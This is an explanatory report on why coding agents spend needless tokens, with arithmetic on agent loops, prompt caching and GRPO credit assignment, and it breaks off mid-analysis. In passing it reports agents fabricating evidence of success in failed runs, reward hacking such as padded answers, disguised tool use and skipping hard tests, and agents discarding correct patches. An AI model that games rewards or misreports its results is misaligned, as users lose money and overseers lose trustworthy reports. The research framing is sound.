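# Token overuse in coding agents and the training rewards that may cause it

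## How coding agents use tokens and how rewards shape them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading code, running commands and editing files until it ends the loop. The text it reads and writes is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually bill by the token. Token overuse means spending tokens on actions that aren't expected to help the task enough to justify their cost. One proposed cause is reinforcement learning, which may have trained agents to take these actions because the reward depended on success but not on cost, or because it was based on something that only looked like good work.

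In an invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent searches the project, opens the function's file at step 3, and opens it again at step 5. It finds the fault and changes two lines, and the project's tests pass at step 20. The agent then continues until step 30 without changing the patch. In those steps it rereads the edited file and two others, runs the passing tests several more times, and writes a one-page summary that the user did not ask for.

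### The agent loop and its arithmetic

The harness is the software between the model and the computer. It supplies the model's instructions and tools and passes results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a request to run something outside the model, such as a search, a shell command or a test. After a tool call, the harness runs the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies with a final message. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result.

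Codex sends the whole conversation so far with each request, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, every file the agent has opened and every test log. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length.

Suppose that each of the 30 calls in the invented run adds 2,000 tokens, so that call *k* reads *k* × 2,000. The run then reads

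2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,000 × 465 = 930,000 tokens,

although only 60,000 distinct tokens ever entered the conversation. The first 20 calls read 420,000 of the total and the ten calls after the tests passed read 510,000. The needless second look at the file put 2,000 tokens into the conversation after call 5, and calls 6 to 30 each read them again. That is 25 rereadings, or 50,000 tokens. Call 5 itself had to read 10,000 tokens to make the request, so skipping it would have saved 60,000. A needless call near the end costs the same 60,000 under these assumptions, because fewer calls reread its result but the call itself reads a longer history.

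The 2,000 tokens added per call is close to real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the conversation grew from one call to the next, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. Thirty calls is a lot for everyday work, where a user's request took 8.8 on average, but not for the bugs in research benchmarks. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) traces one Claude Code run that resolved an issue in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens, close to the 2.55 million that the sum above gives for 50 calls. With the paper's planning aid, the agent resolved the same issue in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, which is about two thirds fewer calls and four fifths fewer tokens.

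Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, which limits this growth. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a much shorter version, a step called compaction. Compaction happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected.

Prompt caching lowers the price of this rereading. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it charges less for that part. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. At those rates, the input of the 30-call run costs $3.72 without caching and about $0.47 with it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, a 2026 case study of Claude Code, reports a similar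 saving in practice. The average request carried about 480,000 prompt tokens, the cache served 99.3% of them, and caching cut the bill by 88.6%. Output costs far more per token ($20 per million on Opus 5.5) because the model has to generate it one token at a time, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains.

Caching does not change how many tokens each request contains, so cached tokens still fill the context window, and their cost adds up. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, cache reads made up 52.6 billion of the 54.9 billion input tokens and 59.5% of the estimated cost, while the models' output made up 11.2% of the cost. The discount also lapses if the user pauses for too long. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, after which the provider has to process the whole history again, including any useless parts.

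Sepidband and colleagues say that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens processed. Caching also reduces computation, because a cache hit reuses earlier work. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) warns that cache reads dominate token totals without representing comparable computation. A raw token count therefore overstates the computation a needless call uses, and counting only the model's output understates it.

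### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try a task, scoring the result, and making the choices that led to high scores more likely. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training run for a coding agent. The researchers drew on 7,249 tasks from Python projects, each with an issue such as a bug report and a test suite to check the fix. The model made ten complete attempts at each task it trained on. An attempt earned 1 if its final patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, this phase of training raised the share of issues the agent solved on a single try from about 20% to 39%.

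Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Golubev and colleagues used a variant of it. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts in ten pass, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failing one about −0.82. Training then applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt.

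Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions in a trajectory to strengthen or weaken, and the solution here is crude. In a passing attempt, a third run of tests that already passed gets the same push as the edit that fixed the bug. A passing attempt gets +1.22 with or without the third run, which alone is no reason to expect reruns to become more common. For that to happen, reruns would have to appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, or spread in some other way.

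Some training of this kind does penalize long attempts. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward once an attempt passed a set number of steps, and the penalty grew with each further step. Extra calls below that threshold carried no penalty.

### Overuse, reward hacking and reward seeking

An outcome-only reward depends on whether the final result is correct, not on how many tokens or tool calls the agent used. The pass-or-fail test score is an example if no length penalty is added. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that such a reward doesn't penalize a needless tool call if the final answer is right.

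The test score is also a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in during training for what the developer wants. The developer presumably wants working software at a sensible price, and a test suite measures only part of that. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that automatic checkers reward the final answer and ignore the steps that led to it, although people often assume such checkers are robust because they are objective. Their survey connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

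Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy reward by exploiting a gap between the proxy and the intended goal. Whether token overuse qualifies depends on how strictly one reads this definition. Researchers at Anthropic define reward hacking as getting high reward while violating the intent of a request. Deleting a failing test fits their definition, but fixing the bug and then running the tests three times hardly does, since the user got what they asked for.

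*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formally defines the term more broadly, as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. In a made-up example, a solved bug is worth $10, and before training the agent solves 50% of bugs at $1 a run, for an average net value of $4. After training, it solves 52% at $2 a run, and the net value falls to $3.20. The test score rose and the net value fell, though the agent found no flaw in the tests and need not have intended anything. If the success rate had reached 70%, the net value would have risen to $5. Some of the extra spending could still be waste, but the overall result would have been better than before training.

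Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward which merely leaves something out, such as cost, is usually no safer than one that measures the wrong thing. If every randomized policy is allowed, any pair of reward functions is open to hacking unless one of them is constant.

Chat models set a precedent when they learned to write long answers. Wang and colleagues class verbosity as reward hacking because longer answers tended to score higher and adding length was easier than improving the answer. Coding agents could be running extra checks for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also applies the term "reward hacking" to "calculator hacking", which means using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Unlike calculator hacking, a redundant test run doesn't misrepresent what the agent is doing.

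Reward seeking means acting on a belief about what a grader rewards, whether or not this involves a loophole. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, say that neither reward seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model might mark every difficult test to be skipped out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward seeker might do nothing wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise classifies rote patterns that developers did not intend as reward hacking and distinguishes them from a motivation to be rewarded. An agent could therefore rerun passing tests from habit, or because it guesses that a grader will read the transcript and approve of diligence, and the trajectory could be identical in both cases.

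### Five explanations for a needless action

Factors other than training could also cause an agent to run its tests a third time. There are at least five possible explanations, and several can apply to the same agent at once.

One possible explanation is that the reward did not penalize tool calls. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that reinforcement learning can make agents overuse tools even on questions they could answer by reasoning alone, and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) identifies rewarding only the outcome as a key cause. If they are right, needless calls should increase during training with such a reward, and developers should see fewer of them if they repeat the same training with a penalty for each call. An increase alone is weak evidence, because the agent may also be learning to use tools well.

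A reward that ignores cost leaves room for overuse but does not by itself produce it. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can zoom in on part of a picture. They rewarded only correct answers and excluded runs that exceeded the turn limit from the calculation instead of counting them as failures. The share of attempts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

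In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues also rewarded the action itself by adding a bonus for correct answers that had used the tool at least once. Tool use climbed to 100% of attempts, but accuracy was 59.9%, only 0.7 points higher. In coding, the equivalent might be a grader that reads the transcript and gives credit for visible testing. A sign of this effect is that the agent's action takes exactly the form the reward counts and becomes less common when trainers remove the bonus. The experiment establishes the mechanism for image questions, but it doesn't show whether any developer of coding agents uses such a bonus.

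An agent may also misjudge its own ability, and so look up what it already knows or reopen a file whose text is still in the conversation. To test for this, researchers can take the tool away on the tasks where the agent used it. If the agent had reported low confidence but is just as accurate without the tool, misjudgment is the likely cause. *Spurious Tool Use* similarly defines a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, which excludes calls made for convenience. That standard is too strict for much of software work, where a check can be worth the tokens it uses even if the agent could do without it. Training can also produce misjudgment, since a reward that ignores token use does not discourage unnecessary calls. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations if improving the agent's self-assessment reduces calls while the reward stays the same.

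Instructions and the harness can also cause extra calls. Codex puts model-specific instructions, permission rules, the developer's settings and user instructions from several sources into the prompt before the user's message. If one of these requires the full test suite before every hand-over, an agent that runs it is following instructions. Compaction can have a similar effect, because an agent may need to reread a file after the harness removes the first reading from the conversation, even though the second reading looks redundant in the log. An experiment can test for these causes by keeping the model fixed and changing the instructions or the harness. If the extra calls disappear, the instructions or the harness are at least part of the cause.

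Finally, the action may be a reasonable check against error. In the 30-call run, at the Opus 5.5 prices above, one extra call costs about two cents in cached input. If fixing a faulty patch would cost $10, the check pays for itself by catching a fault in about one run in 500. If this is the reason for the checks, they should cluster around risky edits, and agents should succeed less often without them.

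Sepidband and colleagues reproduced a method that forbids the agent to run code during a repair. Across three benchmarks and two models, token use fell by 19% to 44%. The share of issues resolved changed by between −3.7 and +5.1 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. This is evidence against explaining a good deal of testing as insurance, at least on benchmark bugs. However, samples of 158 to 218 tasks may be too small to reveal a small loss, and preventing a small loss would be enough to justify a two-cent check. Timing matters too, because a test run after an edit can reveal new damage, while a repeat run with no edit in between can reveal little except tests that give inconsistent results. Such tests are enough of a problem that Golubev and colleagues used 50 repeated runs to screen them out of their training data.

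## What recorded runs show about wasted work

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the work in tens of thousands of coding-agent trajectories was unnecessary. Their estimates range from about a tenth to nearly three quarters, mostly because they measured different things.

### Ways to call an action unproductive

An action can look unproductive because it repeats an earlier one, leaves the final code unchanged, or comes after a correct solution already exists. Researchers can also ask a judge, usually another language model, whether the agent needed the action, or rerun the other actions without it and check whether the task still succeeds.

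These measures disagree even about a short run. Suppose an agent has to fix the date function from the earlier example and takes nine steps:

1. It searches the project for the function's name.
2. It opens the file that contains the function.
3. It opens a settings file to see whether a regional setting causes the fault, and finds nothing wrong there.
4. It opens the function's file again.
5. It corrects the two faulty lines.
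6. It runs the tests, which pass.
7. It runs the same tests again, and they pass again.
8. It tidies a neighbouring function that had no fault.
9. It runs the tests once more, and they pass.

| Measure | Steps it counts as unproductive |
|---|---|
| Same command as an earlier step | 4, 7, 9 |
| Same command, with no edit since | 4, 7 |
| Leaves the final code unchanged | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| Comes after a correct solution exists | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
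| A judge finds it needless in hindsight | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| The task still succeeds if the step is deleted and the others replayed | All except 5 |

Depending on the measure, between two and eight of this run's nine steps were wasted. Every measure counts step 7 as wasted because it repeated the test run with no edit in between. Half the measures also count step 6, the first test run, because it changed no code, came after the fix was already right, and could have been deleted without altering the result. But the agent didn't know the fix was right until the tests passed. If the fix had been wrong, the same command might have been the most useful one in the run.

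*LAMB* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks such as simulated housework, defines redundant actions in a way that avoids this hindsight. An action is redundant if, judging only by what was known before the agent acted, it reveals no new information, makes no change that matters to the task and prepares no later step. In the invented run, that covers the second look at the file, the repeated test and the tidying. It doesn't cover the look at the settings file, which ruled out a possible cause. *LAMB* also treats a fresh check after a change as often necessary. This definition is close to the meaning of token overuse, except that it ignores how many tokens an action uses. An action that uses 50,000 tokens to reveal one trivial fact isn't redundant, but it could easily be a waste of tokens.

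Deleting steps works better for some tasks than for others. *TrajEvolve* (2026) applied the method to household tasks by removing one step, replaying the rest, and labelling the removed step necessary if the task then failed. When the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, this identified its fruitless searches of two drawers as unnecessary and kept the steps that found, cleaned and delivered the knife. In software, an edit usually works whether or not the agent has read the file first, so a replay of the date fix keeps only the edit and discards all the reading from which the agent learned what to change. Researchers can avoid this by letting the agent choose new actions after the deletion, but the result then also depends on the randomness of a new run.

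### Reading that leads nowhere

Much of the apparent waste in coding trajectories is text that agents read and never use. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) checked which lines of each tool output an agent later referred to in its messages, commands or reasoning, for example by mentioning a file path or a number from that line. On average, agents used 27% of the tokens in tool outputs, and they used nothing from 36% of the outputs. File reads were the largest source of tool output text, and agents used 29% of the text from them.

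The counting rule misses some uses. An agent may read a file, rule it out as the source of the fault and never mention it again, or it may read a long test log only to confirm that everything passed. It also can't pick out the lines that matter in a file before reading it. The 73% counted as unused is therefore better evidence that harnesses keep too much text than that agents open too many files.

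Repetition is also common. *TraceLite* (2026) analyzes runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. In these runs, 41.75% of tool results overlapped with at least one other result in the same trajectory. In one case, two different commands returned the same list of code changes, a repeat that a count of identical commands would miss. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) examines 100 trajectories of Trae Agent, then the top-ranked agent on that benchmark, and reports waste in almost all of them. Some of the waste was expired text. After an agent finds the faulty file, for example, most of what it read in other files is no longer useful, though opening them may have been the only way to find the fault.

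Searching takes up even more of the work when the software is large. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 combinations of model and harness on 100 proposals for substantial changes to systems such as Kubernetes and CPython, which averaged 2.4 million lines of code. Agents spent 60.4% of their turns locating code while writing their first solution, and 44.2% while repairing it after failed checks. Even during repair, locating code took more turns than any other activity, including verification. These are shares of turns rather than tokens, so a turn that opens a huge file counts the same as one that runs a single test.

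Most of the code that the agents inspected was outside the reference solution, which is the change that the project's own developers made. Depending on the agent, the developers had changed only 16.1% to 36.3% of the files it inspected and 6.8% to 19.2% of the functions. Some of the other reading was surely necessary, since a programmer often has to read the code that calls a function before changing that function. The agents also missed some of the files that the developers changed, inspecting between 46.4% and 86.4% of them.

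Peng and colleagues gave three agents a file tree and a description of the required interfaces, both derived from the reference solution. The share of tasks the agents solved rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, but their runs did not reliably get shorter. The average number of turns rose from 165.8 to 168.0 for Claude Code with Opus 5 and from 177.2 to 232.0 for OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and fell from 135.2 to 123.8 for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that ignorance of the code's layout is not the main reason for long runs, although the agents may have used the turns they saved on searching to build more of the proposal.

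### Four attempts at every task

Running the same agent on the same task several times can show whether using more tokens helps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* did this with eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2. Each model worked in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and attempted every issue in SWE-bench Verified four times.

An average coding task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. Input accounted for most of the difference. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were again the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. The agent spent about 30% of its calls exploring the code, 34% writing and debugging the fix, 17% validating it, and the rest on setup and closing tasks such as cleanup. In one run examined call by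 call, the cost jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts and summaries.

On the same task, one attempt could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another. On average, though, a model's largest token count for a task was about twice its smallest.

The researchers then ranked each task's four attempts by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off, with the best results at intermediate cost. In the more expensive attempts, agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often. This comparison is better evidence of unproductive spending than most because it holds the model, the harness and the task fixed. It still doesn't show that a token limit would have been harmless, because an attempt may become expensive when the agent tries to recover from an early mistake. The repeated edits may be part of that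 recovery, and the researchers call the pattern only "potentially redundant".

Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average. Ranked by token use, the models fell in nearly the same order on the 230 tasks that all eight solved and on the 100 that all eight failed, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5's token use was less than half a million higher on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2's was about two million higher. Around half of the file actions by Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were on files the agent had already viewed or edited. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 took fewer file actions and repeated fewer of them.

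Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32). Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models also predicted poorly. Each inspected the project and estimated its own token use before starting, but the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models guessed too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task. An agent that predicts its token use this poorly can hardly judge whether an extra check is worth the tokens, whatever its training rewarded.

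### What a judge marks as waste

These totals don't show which tokens an agent didn't need. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify them in runs of six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi-K3. The runs covered SWE-bench Verified and benchmarks of customer service and general tool use. A language model read each complete trajectory and marked whatever could be removed without losing useful work. "Strict waste" meant repeating information already in the conversation, fetching the same unchanged data twice, or padding such as announcing an action just before taking it. "Detours" were attempts that looked reasonable at the time but proved unnecessary.

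The judge marked about 18% of output tokens as waste. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more output tokens than another agent produced in total while solving the same task.

The 18% covers only what the models wrote, not what they read, so it can't be taken as a share of the bill. A duplicate file read counts as one short command, however long the file is. On the other hand, detours made up most of the waste for almost all the models, and a detour isn't overuse if its expected benefit justified the tokens it used, even if it turned out not to help.

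Zeng and colleagues checked the judge by deleting the text it had marked as strict waste from the first part of a trajectory and letting the agent continue from there. They used Kimi-K3, whose full reasoning is visible. On SWE-bench Verified, they removed between 14% and 20% of the text the model had written up to that point, and this did not change the success rate at any of the three points they tried. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, deletion after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, so some of the deleted text was evidently useful. Deletions after the second and third turns did not cause a similar drop.

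They also removed repetition and padding from Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked. This cut 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified, where success went from 89.0% to 89.5%, and 46% on MCP-Atlas, where it fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Removing all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% and 56.0%, respectively. This is good evidence that this one model didn't need a large part of its reasoning on coding tasks. The experiments didn't remove detours, so they didn't test most of what the judge called waste.

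The judge also missed some kinds of waste. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents kept retrying installations that could no longer work. Their output grew substantially, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated each retry as reasonable. Raising Kimi-K3's reasoning effort from "high" to "max" added 0.80 million tokens with no measurable gain in success. On tasks solved at both settings, "max" cost 1.62 times as much, but the waste ratio rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. A method that looks for removable passages can miss that a run is too long overall.

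The share of wasted work rose with context length on some benchmarks and fell or barely changed on others. It varied more between benchmarks than between models, and models with less waste often had the same success rate as models with more.

### Work after the right code exists

The clearest waste would be work that continues after the agent has written a correct solution, which sometimes destroys that solution. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared 16,758 trajectories with the reference patches for their tasks. They examined 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified in which an agent using the SWE-agent harness had edited the right functions but submitted a patch that didn't work. They classed 39.7% of these as coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the correct code and then overwrites it or keeps changing it until the progress is lost.

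Most of those cases are weaker than the name suggests. In 29.1% of the 914 failures, the agent tried at least three edits to the right file, but none survived into the final patch, and it may never have written a correct fix. In another 10.6%, or 97 runs, an intermediate edit shared more than half its tokens with the reference patch before a later edit overwrote or damaged it. In a line-by-line comparison, 30 of the 97 had reproduced the reference patch exactly or almost exactly.

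In five runs, the agent wrote an intermediate patch identical to the reference and then discarded it. Kim, Wang and colleagues submitted those five patches, and all of them passed the full tests. The agents' later work therefore turned a correct solution into a failure, but these runs are about 0.5% of the failures examined. The agents also could not have known they were done, because the tests that decide the benchmark result are hidden from them.

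Failed runs can't show how often agents keep working after a success. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) is more informative because it covers short programming problems with tests the agent can run. Tokenmaxxing means giving agents work in order to increase token spending. Five models solved 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, producing 2,000 trajectories. Agents revised solutions that already passed and distrusted the provided tests in favour of inputs they had made up. Some of this could be prudence, as the provided tests may not cover every case. At equal difficulty, every model wrote significantly more tokens in OCaml than in Python, partly because the agents kept producing OCaml programs that didn't compile.

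Some unnecessary work remains in the final patch, and a measure that treats code as productive if it is left unchanged would count this work as productive. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) traced each block of code in 7,660 successful patches to the step that wrote it and tested whether the solution needed it. On average, about 11% of the code units in a patch were unneeded, and the unneeded code usually changed how the program behaved. Human developers also leave unneeded code, and on SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less of it than the developers who had fixed the same issues.

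### Failed runs and long runs

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer on average. Their step counts list each thought, action and result separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the averages were as follows:

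| Agent | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54.05 steps | 98.62 steps |
| SWE-agent | 151.95 steps | 180.10 steps |
| Prometheus | 146.59 steps | 220.92 steps |

Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping early could save computation on attempts that are bound to fail, which is probably right for some runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, reports that most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent began fabricating evidence of success at the point where recovery became impossible. That point is hard to recognize, since 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

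The difference in average length, however, could arise without any waste at all. Take an agent that always spends 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, and that solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. After 100 tasks of each kind it has 120 successes, 90 of them easy, with an average length of

(90 × 20 + 30 × 60) / 120 = 30 steps,

and 80 failures, 70 of them hard, with an average length of

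(10 × 20 + 70 × 60) / 80 = 55 steps.

Its failed runs are 83% longer, although on any given task failure and success take exactly the same number of steps.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that task difficulty affects how the lengths of failed and successful runs compare. They analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

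The reversed result is also confounded because it compares different agents. Those that solve a contested task are probably stronger, and stronger agents may simply work at greater length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compares four attempts by the same agent at the same task, and there, spending beyond the second-cheapest attempt brought little further benefit.

How agents used their steps was more informative than how many they took. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeeded more often if they waited longer before their first edit (a correlation of 0.68 across agents) and if they devoted more of the run to validation (0.50). These correlations suggest that tests are not necessarily wasted work just because they leave the code unchanged. However, one agent, Trae with a Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

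The share of steps spent on checking hardly varied with the size of the change. Among six representative agents, the strong ones spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation at every level of patch complexity, and the weak ones spent 12% to 19%. Checks meant to guard against mistakes should be concentrated on risky edits, so the steady share looks more like a habit. However, the number of changed lines is only a rough guide to risk, and a constant share still means more tests in a longer run.

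### What engineers' spending buys

Companies often see only how many tokens each engineer used, and some treat that number as a sign of productivity. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (*The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the programming-tools company JetBrains for five weeks and compared their use of coding agents with the code changes they committed.

When an engineer spent twice as much as usual in a week, that week had only about 10% more commits. The researchers sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits, and within each group, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. The heaviest spenders were largely the same people throughout. The available measures of work accounted for 38% of the variation in spending between engineers and 13% of the variation from week to week.

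The rest wasn't necessarily wasted. Up to about two fifths of spending didn't vary with the week's output, but the records don't include what the engineers asked for. In a separate company survey, respondents in technical roles reported using agents for tasks other than writing code, such as research, analysis and planning, in 89% of their evaluations. Commits are also a poor measure of value. The engineers chose how much to use the agents, so even the 10% is an association and not an effect of spending.

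Some of the variation between organizations may come from their incentives. Agarwal and colleagues cite press reports that a Meta employee set up a dashboard where colleagues competed to use the most tokens, and that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. They describe the reports of employees inflating their usage as anecdotal. When employees do inflate their usage, the waste comes from their instructions, so a better-trained agent would not remove it.

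### Why the records cannot identify the cause

Together, the recorded runs leave little doubt that coding agents do unnecessary work, but they don't establish whether training with a reward that ignores token use caused it.

Part of the waste comes from the harness. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 in different harnesses on the same tasks at the same reasoning effort, and it wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another. Three of the harnesses started the coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries. Peng and colleagues found that Opus 5 solved 14 of 100 tasks with either Claude Code or the simpler mini-SWE-agent, but generated five times as many tokens with mini-SWE-agent. The harness can explain these differences without any change in the model's training.

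Other habits persist when the same model runs in a different harness. Zeng and colleagues noticed that Kimi-K3 wrote out from memory what it took to be a project's original fix and later abandoned it. It did this at nearly the same rate in every harness on SWE-bench Verified and almost never on MCP-Atlas. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same language models in SWE-agent, which has about 350 characters of instructions, and OpenHands, which has 5,602. The models did nearly the same amount of validation in both, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run respectively. Such habits presumably come from the model's training, but not necessarily from reinforcement learning. A model might learn to rerun tests from examples written by careful programmers before it receives any reward.

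Comparisons between models have the same problem. GPT-5 used far fewer tokens than Kimi-K2 in the same harness, which could reflect a difference in their rewards, but the two models also differ in training data, architecture and ability. Many older studies don't hold the harness fixed. Rombaut (2026) points out in *Inside the Scaffold* that Majgaonkar and colleagues used different language models with different harnesses, so a difference between two of their agents could come from the model or the harness.

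The persistence of failing agents is just as ambiguous. They may continue with hopeless tasks because training did not penalize extra calls, which left them little reason to give up, or because they cannot recognize that the tasks are hopeless.

None of these studies compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, or two copies trained with and without a penalty for tool calls. They therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning made released agents reread more files or fewer.

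## Why a reward that ignores cost can teach unhelpful actions

The mathematics of training can predict how a given reward should change how often an agent takes a needless action, which we can't learn from recorded runs. If the action has no effect on success, the simplest calculation predicts that the agent will keep taking it equally often, even if the reward ignores cost.

### When a call is worth its cost

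Let *p* be the agent's chance of solving a task, *R* the reward for solving it, *C* the cost of the attempt, and λ (lambda) the weight that training puts on cost. The expected score of an attempt is

*R* × *p* − λ × *C*.

An extra tool call adds Δ*C* to the cost and changes the chance of success by Δ*p*. It raises the expected score if *R* × Δ*p* is greater than λ × Δ*C*. Dividing both sides by *R* gives the condition

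Δ*p* > (λ/*R*) × Δ*C*.

Suppose that one more test run raises the chance of success from 0.900 to 0.902, and that *R* is 1. With λ at zero the right-hand side is zero, so the run pays, because any gain is enough. If training instead subtracts 0.05 for the run, the expected score falls from 0.900 to 0.852 and the agent does better without it. The same calculation for four kinds of call gives:

| Change in the chance of success | Change in expected score, no cost | Change in expected score, cost of 0.05 |
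|---|---|---|
| +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.050 |
| +0.002 | +0.002 | −0.048 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.050 |
| −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.060 |

An outcome-only reward encourages the call in the second row, which a user who pays for tokens may not want. It neither encourages nor discourages the call in the third row, and it discourages the call in the last row even though it ignores cost. The change in the chance of success is what the agent could expect before acting.

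A penalty can also be too large. In the earlier 30-call example, a two-cent check that guarded against a $10 repair broke even at a gain of 0.002. A penalty of 0.05 would be equivalent to 50 cents, 25 times the real price, and would teach the agent to skip many checks that the developer would pay for.

### Credit in a group of eight

The condition above concerns averages, but training uses small groups of attempts. Suppose an agent being trained with GRPO makes eight attempts to fix one bug, and five pass. Four of the five successes and one of the three failures include a useless test run, meaning one that repeats a passing test with no edit in between.

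The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. The advantages are therefore

(1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77 for each success, and

(0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29 for each failure.

The command that started a useless run gets the advantage of its whole attempt. Leaving aside the length of the attempts for now, the pushes add up as follows:

| Attempts | Successes | Failures | Sum of advantages |
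|---|---|---|---|
| With the useless run | 4 | 1 | +1.81 |
| Without it | 1 | 2 | −1.81 |

Training on this batch makes the useless run more likely, because the run appeared in 80% of the successes and 33% of the failures.

A penalty of 0.05 for the run would only lower the sum for the attempts that include it from +1.81 to about +1.65, so training on this batch would still make the run more likely. The penalty has its effect over many batches, because it always lowers the sum, while chance raises it in some batches and lowers it in others.

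### Chance and small benefits

If the test run really has no bearing on success, it was luck that put it in four of the five successes. Keep the same five successes and three failures, and scatter the five useless runs at random among the eight attempts. There are 56 equally likely arrangements:

| Useless runs in successes | Useless runs in failures | Arrangements | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
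| 2 | 3 | 10 | −2.32 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | +1.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | +3.87 |

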